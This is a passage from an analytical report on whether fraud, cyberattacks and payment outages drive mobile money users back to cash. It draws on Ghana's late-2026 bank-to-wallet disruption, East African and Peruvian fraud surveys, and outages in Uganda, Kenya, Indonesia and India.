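A customer sees only that her bank gave one explanation and the central bank gave another, and the obvious conclusion is that her bank hid something. Stanbic also told customers in its message that their funds were safe. That was probably true, but the explanation in the same message soon looked false, so next time she may believe neither. Ghanaians also have reason to doubt such assurances because their regulator closed several banks and hundreds of smaller lenders between 2017 and 2020.

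Vague notices also help thieves, because a caller who claims to be restoring an account sounds believable to customers who don't know why their app has stopped. The Bank of Ghana warned people not to reveal their PINs and one-time passwords. It also directed financial firms to tell customers clearly which services were affected and when to expect them back. If the banks had done that on Friday, scammers would have had less confusion to exploit.

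It is unknown how much trust the banks lost. Customers who blame only their own bank can switch to another. It would be more worrying if people now doubted any official message about digital money, including future assurances that it is safe to return.

### Effects on users and mobile money agents

Many people who have never had a bank account still depend on the link that failed. Suppose a man in Accra receives his salary in a bank account and sends part of it each month to his mother's mobile wallet in the north. On 27 November his bank's app is down. He can still send her money, but he has to queue at a cash machine, take the cash to a mobile money agent, deposit it in his own wallet and send it from there. His mother, who has no bank account, has to wait until he has time to do this.

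Most of the payments at risk appear to have been small transfers like these, based on figures the New Statesman took from Bank of Ghana data. From January to October 2026, the two main channels that failed handled 519.6 million transactions worth GH¢911.5 billion. Transfers between banks averaged 19.4 million a month, worth GH¢85 billion. Subtracting them leaves roughly 33 million transfers a month between bank accounts and wallets, averaging about GH¢190, or $16. That is close to the $17 worldwide average for a mobile money transaction, so the figures look sound. These small transfers made up more than three in five of the affected payments but only about 7 percent of the money.

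The lower daily limits probably hurt poor customers less than the broken link did. Press accounts of the statement do not give the limits in cedis, but a limit would have to be very low to stop a GH¢190 transfer. Traders who pay suppliers from a wallet were more likely to be affected. The Bank of Ghana told anyone who needed to move more than the limit to visit a bank branch and verify their identity. That is little help to a market trader whose only account is a wallet and who may live hours from the nearest branch.

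Mobile money agents, who earn commission on each deposit and withdrawal, lost business because the central bank set daily and monthly limits on what they could handle for the first time, and because service disruptions slowed the remaining transactions. Citi Newsroom's *MoMo agents report decline in earnings as BoG restrictions slow transactions* (2026) covers a 30 November statement by the United Mobile Money Agents Association of Ghana, which said the disruptions "can translate into reduced earnings". The association gave no figures, and its members would benefit if the limits were lifted. But it accepted that the limits were needed, which makes its complaint more credible.

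The association also asked customers not to blame mobile money agents for the restrictions, which suggests that some already did. For many poor users, the shopkeeper who acts as an agent is the only person from the payment system they ever meet. A villager who goes home without her cash is more likely to remember the kiosk that turned her away than a directive from Accra. A monthly limit could also keep causing trouble after the banks recover, because a busy agent might use it up well before the month ends.

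Whether customers lost money is disputed. The Bank of Ghana found no sign of compromised deposits, and neither it nor the Cyber Security Authority answered Greig's question about stolen funds. Habib Iddrisu, an opposition whip, told Parliament that many people had lost money and that some had still not received their salaries by 3 December. He gave no count, and his political role gives him reasons to make the damage sound large. His salary claim is easier to believe, because the suspension stopped transfers that some employers may have used to pay staff.

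Asare said that the institution, not the customer, would bear any loss, and that anyone whose money had disappeared should report it to the central bank. The government also opened a free phone line. Iddrisu called it from the floor of Parliament and heard a recording saying the number was incorrect. The minister and a member of his own side got through, but the Speaker heard the same recording as Iddrisu, according to the Ghanaian Times. A victim in a village who hears that recording may never call again.

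### What would reveal a return to cash

Nobody yet knows whether Ghanaians have stopped using digital money or begun hoarding cash. The reports from the first two weeks contain complaints and official assurances, but no survey of users or count of withdrawals. The attacks could even increase mobile money use, because bank customers who lost access to their apps had a reason to turn to wallets that still worked.

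The best evidence will come from the monthly series in the Bank of Ghana's Summary of Economic and Financial Data, which covers the payment channels, mobile money and the money supply. The number of active wallets would show whether people stopped using them, but the total balance held in wallets is the better first measure because it would also fall if people kept their wallets active but emptied them. A recovery in transfers between banks and wallets would show whether customers came back once the link reopened.

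November's figures will probably understate any effect, since the trouble began late in the month. December's will be hard to interpret because Christmas raises spending every year. Comparing them with December 2025 makes more sense than comparing them with November, but the emergency limits will still hold down the value of transactions, whether or not people are afraid. The limits should have less effect on the number of transactions and active wallets.

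Cash held outside banks would normally be the most direct measure of hoarding, but new banknotes make it harder to interpret this time. B&FT's *The banking cyber-attacks* (2026) notes that the Bank of Ghana put a new series into circulation on 1 December, while eight or more banks were still partly offline. People may hold both old and new notes for a while, or bring out hidden savings to exchange them, and either would change the figure for reasons unrelated to the attacks. A rise in cash would be stronger evidence of hoarding if wallet balances fell at the same time and stayed down into early 2027, after the limits had ended.

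## Do people use digital finance less after being defrauded?

Ghana's payment data will take months to show whether people have gone back to cash. In surveys from other countries, most fraud victims say they became more careful but kept using digital finance. A minority say they cut back, and fewer say they stopped using a service, but these surveys are bad at finding people who quit.

### Whom the surveys reached

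Most of the figures come from CGAP and from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research nonprofit. In every country, IPA's interviewers stopped shoppers in markets until they had 25 interviews in each market. They interviewed only adults who had used mobile money, mobile banking or a mobile money agent in the past 12 months.

*Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,000 interviews, half in Nairobi and Mombasa and half in two rural counties. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,001 people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) and *Philippines 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) contain similar figures.

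These samples heavily overrepresent urban users. Half of the Kenyans interviewed were urban, compared with a quarter of the country's users, and the gap was wider in Uganda. IPA says the Kenyan and Ugandan samples do not represent those countries' users, although CGAP's blog post *Fraud in Digital Finance* calls the surveys national. Two other surveys do represent their countries' users. Rwanda's central bank interviewed 1,043 users in October 2025, and Peru's financial regulator interviewed 1,007 the same year. CGAP summarises both surveys in its working paper on fraud.

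The table covers the 12 months before each survey. IPA aimed for 1,000 interviews per country.

| Country | Users interviewed | Received a fraud attempt | Lost money | Losers per 100 people who received an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,000 | 70% | 14% | 20 |
| Uganda | 1,001 | 61% | 9% | 15 |
| Tanzania | Target of 1,000 | 86% | 6% | 7 |
| Rwanda | 1,043 | 84% | 15% | 18 |
| Peru | 1,007 | 47% | 10% | 21 |
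| Philippines | Target of 1,000 | 18% | 8% | 44 |

Differences in scammers' skill are unlikely to explain why the last column varies so much. Tanzanians were almost five times as likely as Filipinos to report an attempt, yet less likely to report a loss. People probably differ in what they count as an attempt. Someone who regularly deletes scam texts may report all of them, or only a phone call that nearly fooled them. The share who lost money is a safer comparison because a loss is less open to interpretation.

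Two of the surveys have an earlier round, which allows a rough check on whether fraud attempts rose as AI tools spread. In Kenya, the share of users who had received an attempt in the past year was 69 percent in 2021 and 70 percent in 2025. In Uganda, it rose from 49 to 61 percent. The Kenyan comparison is loose, since IPA interviewed people by phone in 2021 and in markets in 2025. It also could not show much of an increase, because once most users receive at least one attempt a year, extra attempts mostly reach people already counted. The number of attempts per person would be a better measure. In 2025, 37 percent of users in Kenya and Uganda said they typically received more than one a month, as did 67 percent in Tanzania.

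### What victims say they did

In the three East African countries, IPA asked people who had lost money how they had responded.

| Response | Kenya | Uganda | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became more cautious | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Changed PIN or password | 46% | 45% | 17% |
| Cut use across all services | 8% | 10% | 13% |
| Left the provider | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| Stopped using the service entirely | 3% | 7% | 5% |

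The bottom rows are based on very few people. In Kenya, 140 of the 1,000 respondents had lost money in the past year, and 3 percent of 140 is about four people. If the question went to all of the roughly 360 people who had ever lost money, 3 percent is about eleven. The Ugandan figure of 7 percent represents between six and fifteen people. These numbers are too small to show that Ugandan victims are twice as likely to quit as Kenyan ones.

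It is also unclear whether any of these people left digital finance. "The service" could mean mobile loans, for example, and someone who stops using those may still use a digital wallet every day. Everyone in the sample had used some digital service within the past year.

Victims left their provider most often in Tanzania, where several mobile money firms compete. *Understanding Digital Financial Services Consumers in Tanzania* (Blackmon, Annan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 percent of mobile money users there held accounts with more than one provider. In Kenya, where one provider has nearly the whole market, unhappy victims have almost no alternative. This pattern is consistent with the idea that losing trust in one provider does little harm to inclusion where customers can switch, but the samples are so small that it could be chance.

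If the figures are taken at face value, the effect on all users is modest. If 14 percent of Kenyan users lose money in a year and 8 percent of those cut their use, about one user in a hundred cuts back each year because of a loss. The same calculation gives a similar share in Uganda and Tanzania. Between three and six users in every thousand stop using a service after a loss. These estimates assume that the answers describe people who lost money in the past year.

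Rwanda's figure is about ten times higher, with 10 percent of users saying they had reduced their use. But that answer covers fraud "and other risks", and far more people run into some problem than lose money to a thief.

Another way to look for the effect is to ask people who left a provider why they did. IPA found that 37 percent of Kenyan respondents had stopped using a payment provider at some point, mostly because they lacked money to transact with. In Uganda 47 percent had, mainly because they had trouble getting into their accounts. In the Philippines 17 percent had, mostly because they no longer needed the service or had account problems. Fraud was not the main reason in any of the three countries. It may have caused some of the access problems, because a thief who takes over a phone number also locks out its owner, but a forgotten PIN is a more common cause.

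Among fraud victims in Kenya, 87 percent felt anxious, 72 percent lost confidence and 67 percent felt embarrassed or ashamed. Only 8 percent cut their use, perhaps partly because the others had little choice. Of the Kenyan respondents who worked for an employer, 59 percent had received wages by phone. A worker whose boss pays into her mobile wallet, and whose mother expects money from it, cannot easily go back to cash on her own.

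Another part of the explanation may be that the survey's answer options don't include keeping an account but using it less. A woman who now withdraws all the money from her digital wallet on payday might tell an interviewer only that she has become more cautious, which would put her among the 92 percent, alongside people who merely stopped answering calls from unknown numbers.

### Peru's 11 percent

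The most alarming figures on people leaving digital finance come from Peru. With CGAP's support, the country's regulator, the Superintendencia de Banca, Seguros y AFP (SBS), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,007 digital finance users. In the previous year, 47 percent of them had encountered fraud or scams. Of those, 21 percent, or about 100 people, lost money. In one group of respondents, 25 percent had cut their use of digital finance, 11 percent had stopped altogether, and 17 percent had changed their phone company, provider or mobile money agent.

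CGAP's blog post and working paper describe that group differently. The blog post says they were users who had experienced fraud, and cites them as proof that "many users do not come back." The working paper says they were users exposed to risks "including fraud, data misuse, network downtime, and lack of transparency."

The working paper is very probably right that the denominator is users who had experienced at least one of several problems, including fraud. According to the paper, more than half of the users exposed to these risks reported a negative impact. The three responses add up to 53 percent, which fits if all three are shares of that group. The later blog post cites the paper and seems to have shortened its description.

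The published figures therefore can't show how many people stopped or cut back because of fraud. Someone who gave up on a banking app after it failed for a week is part of the 11 percent who stopped, as is someone who stopped after losing their savings to fraud. The group these percentages describe includes at least 47 percent of the sample, because that many had encountered fraud, and could include all of it. So between 5 and 11 percent of all users surveyed stopped using the services, and between 12 and 25 percent cut their use.

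The 11 percent figure for stopping "altogether" is hard to interpret because the survey covered digital finance users, and someone who has stopped altogether is no longer one. SBS, like IPA, may have accepted anyone who had used a service within the past year. In that case, some respondents really had left, and Peru offers some of the few direct observations of exit anywhere. Alternatively, respondents may have stopped using one service and kept another, in which case the figure does not measure exit.

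### Lower trust, and what it is worth

Victims do trust providers less. The CGAP paper reports this for users in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda who had been targeted by fraud or lost money to it, and the blog post also reports it for users in Rwanda who had lost money. IPA measures trust with an index built from people's ratings of how well providers protect their privacy, guard against fraud and resolve problems.

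Other problems besides fraud are also associated with low trust scores. In Kenya, Blackmon and colleagues found lower trust among people who had experienced any of the problems they asked about, especially unclear fees and trouble with customer care. In Uganda, the strongest links were with overcharging by mobile money agents, customer care problems and fraud. Users in both countries were more confident that providers would keep their money safe from fraud than that providers would help them resolve a problem. This supports the earlier suspicion that recourse is the weak point.

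IPA asked people who had sought help with any kind of problem whether they had then switched provider, cut their use or stopped. In Kenya, 31 percent of those dissatisfied with the outcome had done at least one of these, against 10 percent of those who were satisfied. The figures were 36 and 16 percent in Uganda, and 54 and 19 percent in Tanzania. These gaps probably overstate how many people better complaint handling would keep, because those with the largest losses are likely to be both the least satisfied and the most likely to leave. In Kenya, about half of fraud victims sought help, and most of those who did were dissatisfied, whereas 68 percent of all complainants were satisfied.

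People may also report more fraud because they already distrust their provider. They are more likely to see a confusing deduction as theft and to remember it when an interviewer asks.

Nor does low trust reliably reduce use. Only 36 percent of the Kenyan respondents fully trusted mobile money agents, and 95 percent used them.

### Why comparing victims with other users misleads

People who use digital finance more are more exposed to fraud. CGAP's blog post *Findex 2025 why financial inclusion needs to be more responsible* reports that 2 percent of phone owners in Sub-Saharan Africa had lost money to scams in the past year, according to the World Bank's Findex survey. CGAP's own surveys of digital finance users found 8 percent in Senegal and 5 percent in Côte d'Ivoire. Peru shows a similar gap. *Acciones de Educación Financiera* (2025), a presentation by the regulator, SBS, reports that 16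 percent of Peruvians said they had been exposed to financial fraud, compared with 47 percent of digital finance users in the later survey. The surveys asked different questions in different years, so greater use of digital finance can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

Comparing victims with non-victims can hide a large drop in use if heavy users are defrauded more often. Suppose 100 heavy users make 30 transactions a month and 100 light users make six. Over a year, 20 of the heavy users and five of the light users are defrauded, and each victim then cuts her use by a third. The 25 victims now average 16.8 transactions a month, and the 175 others average 17.0. A researcher who compared the two groups would see almost no difference, though the victims averaged about 25 before the fraud.

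Surveys of users also miss people who have quit. Suppose 100 people lose money to fraud and 20 of them give up digital finance within a month. A survey of people who used digital finance in the past year could still include all 20 if it took place six months later. After 18 months, it would include only the 80 who stayed, and it would look as if no victim had quit. This could matter a good deal in Kenya, where 36 percent of respondents had lost money at some time but only 14 percent in the past year, so many of the frauds were old enough for surveys to miss the victims who quit.

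The third weakness is that people report their own behaviour. IPA could check some of its answers by sending trained shoppers to mobile money agents. According to customers in Uganda, 27 percent of agents had no price list on display, but the shoppers found none at 42 percent of the places they visited. If customers misremember whether a price list was on display, they may also misremember how often they sent money.

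Victims also have to judge what they would have done without the fraud, which is harder than remembering what they did. A trader who loses $20 to a caller in the same month that her sales collapse may well blame the caller for the drop in her payments. Shame biases answers in the opposite direction, because some victims will not admit the loss.

Comparing victims with non-victims tends to hide a fall in use, and so does sampling only recent users. Asking victims for their reasons could overstate or understate the fall. The 3 to 7 percent of East African victims who say they stopped probably understates the share who did, because interviewers were least likely to meet the people most affected.

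### Stronger designs

A field experiment avoids the heavy-user problem because chance decides who receives the treatment. The economist Francis Annan ran one in Ghana on overcharging, in which mobile money agents take more than the official fee. Annan gave people in randomly chosen local markets information about the official fees and how to report overcharging. Agents in those markets then overcharged less, and customers used mobile money more.

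This is stronger evidence that dishonesty reduces use than any of the surveys provide. Heavy users should have been about equally common in the markets with and without the information, so they cannot explain the difference.

The evidence from Ghana doesn't yet show how scams affect use, partly because the information may have raised use directly. In Tanzania, Blackmon and colleagues found that people overestimated the price of sending money to another person but underestimated the price of withdrawing cash. If Ghanaians also overestimated the price of sending money, learning the real fee could have led them to send more, even if no one had stopped cheating.

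Overcharging also differs from phone scams. It is small and repeated, and the customer knows who did it, so she can compare the fee with an official list and switch to another kiosk. A scam call comes from a stranger and may happen once a year, which leaves her with nobody to avoid and no list to check. Information that helps customers deal with a dishonest shopkeeper may therefore do little against a cloned voice. An experiment that reduces dishonesty also cannot show that a rise in fraud would reduce use by the same amount, particularly if people leave quickly and return slowly.

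*Digital payments* (Annan, Cheung and Giné, 2024), a review of research on what holds back digital payments in poorer countries, places this experiment among studies of costs and fraud as barriers to use. The review also describes a study by Mariani and colleagues that links crime to payment behaviour in Brazil, though the crime is bank robbery rather than fraud. Gangs there blow up branches to steal the cash, which closes a branch for weeks. After a robbery, more people used Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, and the value of their payments rose. Payments also rose in neighbouring areas, while deposits hardly changed.

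People moved to Pix mainly because cash was scarce, not because they had become afraid of it, so this is not simply the Ghanaian question in reverse. But a researcher could use the same method to study scams. They could use records, rather than people's memories, to compare payments in towns that a wave of scams had just reached with payments in towns it had not.

Following the same victims over time would be better still, but the surveys above interviewed each person only once. The 2021 and 2025 rounds in Kenya and Uganda used different samples. Rwanda's survey is meant as a baseline for a national plan on digital finance, according to KT Press' *New survey reveals consumer digital fraud risks in Rwanda* (2025). A second round could show whether fraud had become more common, but it could show what victims did next only if the central bank interviewed the same people again.

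Providers could answer this question from their records of transactions before and after a theft, but they often lack a list of victims. CGAP's 2017 brief *Fraud in Mobile Financial Services* cites research in which only 11 percent of customers who had trouble with mobile money complained through formal channels. Kenyan fraud victims now seem to do so more often, but half still don't. A study based on complaints would therefore miss many victims, perhaps including those who stopped using the service without complaining.

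It might be easier to ask victims for their own records. In a 2024 household survey of 2,867 Tanzanian adults, Blackmon and colleagues asked mobile money users to share their account statements. Of those who were able to request a statement, 99 percent agreed, but technical problems meant the researchers could obtain only 56 percent of the statements. They used the 548 statements collected at the start to measure everyday use, and found that 83 percent of these people had made a transaction in the past 30 days. If the interview had also recorded the date of each person's last fraud, the statements could have shown their use before and after it. This method would still miss people who had closed their accounts or lost their phones.

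### People who never join

The user surveys cannot count people who never opened an account because fraud put them off. The 2017 CGAP brief said only that fear of fraud "may play a role" in limiting uptake among low-income people, and the evidence has not become much more precise since.

Findex asks adults without an account why they have none. *Restoring Trust in Digital Finance* (2026), by Women's World Banking, a nonprofit that works on women's access to finance, reports that roughly half of them give lack of trust as a reason, which would be some 650 million people. But lack of trust is much broader than fear of fraud. It also covers people who expect hidden charges, remember a bank that failed, or want to keep their money out of the government's sight, and the figure doesn't show how many people fear fraud.

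The half is also hard to compare with the tiny share of account owners who gave distrust as their reason for paying shops in cash. Those account owners had to choose a single main reason, whereas Findex has usually let people without an account name several. A person with no money to deposit can sincerely add that she doesn't trust banks, but she might not open an account even if she trusted them.

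In two of the surveys, people cited distrust less often than some other obstacles. Blackmon and colleagues asked Tanzanian mobile money users what restricted their use, even a little. High fees came first, at 58 percent, followed by difficulty using the service and shops that don't accept it. Worries about safety and trust came fourth, at 39 percent. In the Kenyan survey, 18 percent of the people who did not use mobile loans cited lack of trust, while nearly a third said the loans did not fit their needs. Deciding to take a loan also differs from deciding to use a mobile wallet, since a borrower may fear the lender more than thieves.

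People weigh the risk of digital fraud against the risks of using cash. The Tanzanian respondents thought cash was easier and cheaper to use than mobile money, but they rated it poorly for safety. A market trader who has had her takings stolen on the bus home may still prefer mobile money even after hearing about scam calls.

How non-users hear about fraud could matter as much as how common it is. In Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, most people targeted by a fraud attempt warned friends and family, and users often learned to recognise scams from people they knew. These warnings can help people who already have a mobile wallet. But people without one have no experience of transfers arriving safely, so a story about theft may be most of what they know about mobile money.

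Such stories may put many people off, but they have not stopped growth. Mobile money ownership in Sub-Saharan Africa rose quickly between 2021 and 2024, when scam attempts were already common in East Africa. Growth might have been faster without the scams. Growth may also have helped hide the damage, because each new user makes the service more useful to the people she knows.

Annan and colleagues describe a study of a payment app in Costa Rica, where people used the app more as a larger share of their neighbours or co-workers joined. If the same holds for mobile money, a villager who never opens a wallet because she fears fraud makes the service slightly less useful to her relatives in the city, even if they don't fear fraud themselves.

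## Do outages send poor households back to cash?

In the best-documented cases, national use of mobile money kept growing after outages that lasted up to about a week. National totals make it hard to tell what the poorest users did. During an outage, many of them cannot return to cash, because their money is in the wallet that has stopped working. They are more likely to withdraw it once service comes back.

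### What an outage costs a household

Someone with banknotes at home can wait for a wallet to start working again, but few poor users have much in reserve. Blackmon and colleagues asked Ugandan users how hard it would be to find $52 in an emergency, which is more than half a month's income for the median household in the survey areas. Seventy-eight percent said it would be difficult to find within a week, and 51 percent within a month. In Kenya, the researchers asked about $100, and 95 percent said they would struggle to find it within a week.

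A second wallet helps only if its provider is still working and the wallet already has money in it. Thirty-eight percent of the Ugandans had only ever used one payment provider.

The best description of what happens in an outage comes from a shutdown ordered by a government. On 18 February 2016, election day, Uganda's communications regulator told phone companies to switch off mobile money, and service was off for nearly four days. CGAP's *The Impact of Shutting Down Mobile Money in Uganda* draws on informal interviews with people affected. A student called Brian usually paid for electricity by phone. The utility's offices were closed for the election, so he spent four days without lights. About half of the 800,000 grid customers had prepaid meters like his.

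Parents could not pay school fees either. Bridge International Academies, which ran 49 schools in Uganda and required electronic payment, received about 50 bank transfers during the shutdown and more than 1,000 payments the day after it ended. It gave parents an extra week to avoid turning children away. A solar company that accepted only mobile money gave its customers four days of free power, without which about 10,000 of them would have lost electricity.

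These families mostly paid late, and the harm depended on whether the school or power company would wait. But traders can lose a sale for good. Suppose a woman buys $40 of tomatoes each morning and sells them for $50, mostly to customers who pay by phone. If nobody can pay her on Friday and the tomatoes rot, she loses the day's $10 profit and the $40 she spent on stock, which takes four good days' profit to replace.

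Mobile money agents lose income immediately. When Uganda restricted mobile money again around the January 2026 election, Mirembe Tracy's earnings in Kampala fell from as much as $130 a week to nothing, because nearly all of them came from commission on withdrawals. She had used the money to pay her rent, according to the BBC's *Slashed incomes and gamers go cold turkey* (2026). Some agents also lose sales of other goods. In 2016, customers stopped coming altogether to a mobile money agent called Moses, who also sold groceries, and he estimated that he lost $150 in revenue.

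### How often the service fails

Short failures are a normal part of using mobile money. The table shows the share of users who experienced a poor network or downtime in the previous year.

| Country | Who answered | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda, 2025 | 1,001 users in markets | 74% |
| Côte d'Ivoire, published 2022 | Mobile money users in a nationally representative phone survey | 61% |
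| Tanzania, 2025 | About 1,000 users in markets | 60% |
| Kenya, 2025 | 1,000 users in markets | 47% |

The East African figures come from IPA, and the Ivorian figure comes from CGAP's *Consumer Risks and Digital Financial Services* (2022). In Uganda, network trouble was more common than attempted fraud. Poorer Ugandans were more likely to report a problem with service quality.

A poor network does not always mean an outage. Some of these people probably had to retry a transaction, while others could not send money all day, and the published shares combine the two groups.

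CGAP's *Seven Customer Risks that Need Attention Now*, from about a decade earlier, found that users cited being unable to transact because of downtime more often than any other risk. It had affected 59 percent of users in Uganda and 52 percent in Kenya. Those figures come from differently designed surveys, so they cannot show whether service has improved since.

People who put up with outages every year are unlikely to abandon mobile money over one more. If an AI-driven cyber incident stopped a Ugandan wallet for two hours, most customers would probably blame the network. Frequent failures may still do unnoticed damage by giving people a good reason to withdraw their pay at once rather than save it in the wallet. As with fraud, the surveys leave out people who had already given up on mobile money.

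### The break-in at Pegasus Technologies

Uganda also had an early version of the attack that many people now fear. On 3 October 2020, hackers broke into Pegasus Technologies, an aggregator that connected phone companies, banks and money transfer services so that customers could send money between them. Quartz reported that the hackers used about 2,000 SIM cards. They instructed banks to send money to the phone companies, which credited it to the wallets on those SIM cards. They stole at least $3.2 million, and some reports gave a much higher figure.

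In response, Stanbic Bank and Bank of Africa stopped transfers between bank accounts and wallets, and the phone companies MTN and Airtel stopped transfers between their networks. MTN and Airtel reconnected on 12 October, nine days after the break-in, according to PML Daily (2020). Many of the same kinds of link failed in Ghana six years later.

During the incident, poor customers could still do most of what they use a wallet for. MTN Uganda's *MTN clarifies on the incident related to it's mobile money services* (2020) stated that the incident had not affected customers' balances and that deposits, withdrawals and transfers between MTN users "were never affected nor compromised at any stage." That may be true of the break-in, but Quartz reported that an MTN system upgrade on 6 October interrupted calls, data and mobile money. A customer who tried to withdraw cash that day had some reason to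 doubt the statement.

Mobile money use in Uganda grew despite the break-in. Ugandans made more than 1 billion transactions in the quarter that began two days before it, up from 954 million in the previous quarter. This was the most on record, according to the regulator's count in the Kampala Post's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 28 Million in Uganda* (2021). The value of transactions also reached a record 10.3 trillion shillings in December, according to central bank figures in Daily Monitor's *Mobile money transactions hit all-time high in December* (2021).

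These totals rule out a large and lasting fall, but not a short one. If transactions in October had dropped 10 percent below the previous quarter's monthly average, the quarter's total would still have passed 1 billion with November and December each about 12 percent above that average. Such a rise is plausible because people spend more before Christmas.

The pandemic also makes the growth hard to interpret. According to Daily Monitor's *Uganda* (2021), the value of mobile money transactions rose 28.2 percent in 2020, compared with 2.9 percent in 2019. Covid-19 gave people a strong reason to avoid cash, and the economy was recovering from a lockdown. Growth might have been faster without the break-in.

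Ugandans added 1.8 million mobile money accounts in the quarter before the break-in but only 325,000 in the quarter after it. The news may have reduced uptake by frightening off people who had never had a wallet. But the 325,000 matches the change in the total, from 27.7 million to 28 million, so it seems to be new accounts minus closed ones. A provider closing idle accounts that autumn could have caused the same drop. The earlier figure may also have been unusually high because people who could not register during the lockdown did so afterwards.

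### Kenya, Indonesia and India

Kenya's disruption began in late July 2023, when a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan flooded eCitizen, the government's online services portal, with traffic. For several days Kenyans had trouble using public services and buying electricity, and many complained that M-PESA payments were failing. There is no sign that Kenyans turned against mobile money. In 2025 Blackmon and colleagues found that 65 percent of the users they interviewed fully trusted mobile money providers, a higher share than fully trusted banks' phone services or mobile money agents.

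Bank Syariah Indonesia, the country's largest Islamic bank, had a more serious failure that May. Its app and cash machines stopped working on the 8th, and the bank took several days to restore everything. LockBit, a criminal group that locks or steals companies' data for ransom, claimed responsibility. The group said it had taken the records of about 15 million people, and later published data. Customers could not simply return to cash, because the cash machines had failed too. Even with the app restored, other criminals can still buy the leaked customer details.

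A ransomware attack on C-Edge Technologies in India shows how trouble at one supplier can spread to many banks. C-Edge provides banking software to small banks, many of them rural or cooperative. After the attack, the National Payments Corporation of India disconnected C-Edge from the country's retail payment systems on 31 July 2024. Customers of about 300 banks could not make payments through those systems until the corporation reconnected C-Edge the next day. Reuters reported that these banks handled only about 0.5 percent of the country's payments by volume.

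An outage of that size would be too small to see in India's national figures. If every customer of those banks had stopped paying digitally for the whole of August, the national total would have fallen by half a percent. Even a one-day nationwide outage removes only about 3 percent of a month's payments, and less if people catch up the next day, as the Ugandan parents did.

The Indian case would suit a study because many villages have customers of several banks. A researcher could compare cash withdrawals, before and after 31 July, by customers whose bank used C-Edge and by neighbours whose bank did not. Any difference that emerged in the following months would probably come from the outage, since both groups would have had the same harvest, festivals and news.

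### What people do when service returns

Economists find politically ordered shutdowns useful to study because their timing doesn't depend on how well the payment system is working. CGAP called Uganda's 2016 shutdown close to a natural experiment. It found that many users emptied their mobile money wallets as soon as service came back, which it took as a sign of lost trust.

The election itself could also explain why people emptied their wallets. Ugandans had put extra money into them beforehand because they expected the banks to close and feared violence. At one provider, deposits rose by 400 percent. Many people would have withdrawn this reserve after the election even if the service had worked throughout. The shutdown covered the whole country, so there was no unaffected region to compare, and CGAP has no figures for how much people withdrew or when they put it back. The withdrawals are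 good evidence that people wanted cash that week, but weak evidence that they had stopped trusting mobile money.

*Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (2026) suggests why withdrawals might peak late. It simulates customers who remember failed payments and pass on rumours, and shops that may keep signalling trouble after the system recovers, as a "cash only" sign would. Under those assumptions, pressure to withdraw can be greatest while the service is already improving. Letting them pay by instant transfer instead always reduced the peak in customers avoiding the failed service, but did not always reduce the total they withdrew. The simulation shows that a late rush is possible, but nobody has tested it on real withdrawals from mobile wallets.

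The best evidence from real households comes from hurricanes. *On the Resilience of Payment Methods*, published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, uses an event study to track spending before and after each hurricane. The hurricanes changed how people paid only where the power or network failed. There, people paid in cash because cards had stopped working, and they also held extra cash as a precaution. They later spent that extra cash, which kept cash payments high for a while after the emergency. If this explanation is right, part of the return to cash ends once people have spent what they set aside.

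Poor households might behave differently. Many households in that study stockpiled on credit before the storm, but a Ugandan trader who cannot find $52 in a week is unlikely to be able to do that. She may never build up the extra cash she needs to get through an outage, or she may sell something to get it. She may also have less reason to return to digital payments if her customers and suppliers still accept cash.

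Digital payments can fall during an outage because people buy less, not only because they switch to cash. Banco de España found that during the April 2025 blackout in Spain, some shops closed and some customers put off buying.

Repeated failures may do more harm than a single one. In January 2026 Russians withdrew more cash than in any month since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and about 1.1 trillion rubles ($13.5 billion) left the banking system, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Experts linked this to persistent connection failures and tighter financial controls. People who fear that their bank will block their card have a reason to hold cash even when the network works, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from outages. Most Russians also have bank accounts, unlike many mobile money users in Africa, who may respond differently.

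Uganda is the best place to look for the effect of repeated outages, since it has shut down the internet around three elections in a row. In January 2026, mobile money was disrupted for longer than the internet. The government began restoring the internet on 17 January, but Pulse Uganda (2026) reported afterwards that customers could send money while withdrawals remained unreliable. This is a particular problem for poor families, because a mother who receives $20 she cannot turn into cash may not be able to spend it in her village. The mobile money companies later told customers that they had fully restored the service (Masaba, 2026).

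*Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Uganda's Digital Economy* (2026), by CIPESA, a group that studies internet policy in Africa, estimates that the shutdown halted up to 40 percent of daily digital transactions. It does not explain how it reached that figure, and it has no data on use afterwards. It also reports that Ugandans made 2.48 billion mobile money transactions in the last quarter of 2025, about two and a half times as many as in the quarter of the Pegasus break-in, so earlier interruptions had not stopped the market from growing.

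All of these outages were short compared with the time it takes a family to change how it handles money, so they don't show what a longer outage would do. If a wallet failed for three months, employers would have to pay in cash and sons in the city would have to send money home with a bus driver. Once everyone had made those arrangements, one person could not easily go back to the wallet alone.

### When money disappears

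Customers will probably react differently if money is missing when an outage ends, because they can wait for service to return but waiting won't restore their balance. The Pegasus thieves took money from companies and left customers' balances alone, which may be one reason Ugandans kept using their wallets. A provider's collapse can lock customers out of their money altogether, which has effects closer to those of a scandal than those of an outage.

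Small unexplained losses are already fairly common. In Uganda, 6 percent of users had lost money from their accounts in the past year for reasons other than fraud, unexpected fees or overcharging. Half of them had sent it to the wrong number, but more than a quarter (only about 16 people in the sample) could not say what had happened to it. Fewer than half of those who lost money this way sought help.

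A cyberattack would make such losses harder to sort out. Suppose a woman sends her brother $20 just before the provider shuts down its systems. Her balance falls, but his doesn't rise. The provider may correct this automatically when it restarts, or she may have to complain. If thousands of customers complain in the same week, she could wait a long time without knowing whether the payment was delayed or stolen. Customers with a payment stuck halfway are therefore the group most worth following in the study of use after an outage.

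### Outages caused by repairs

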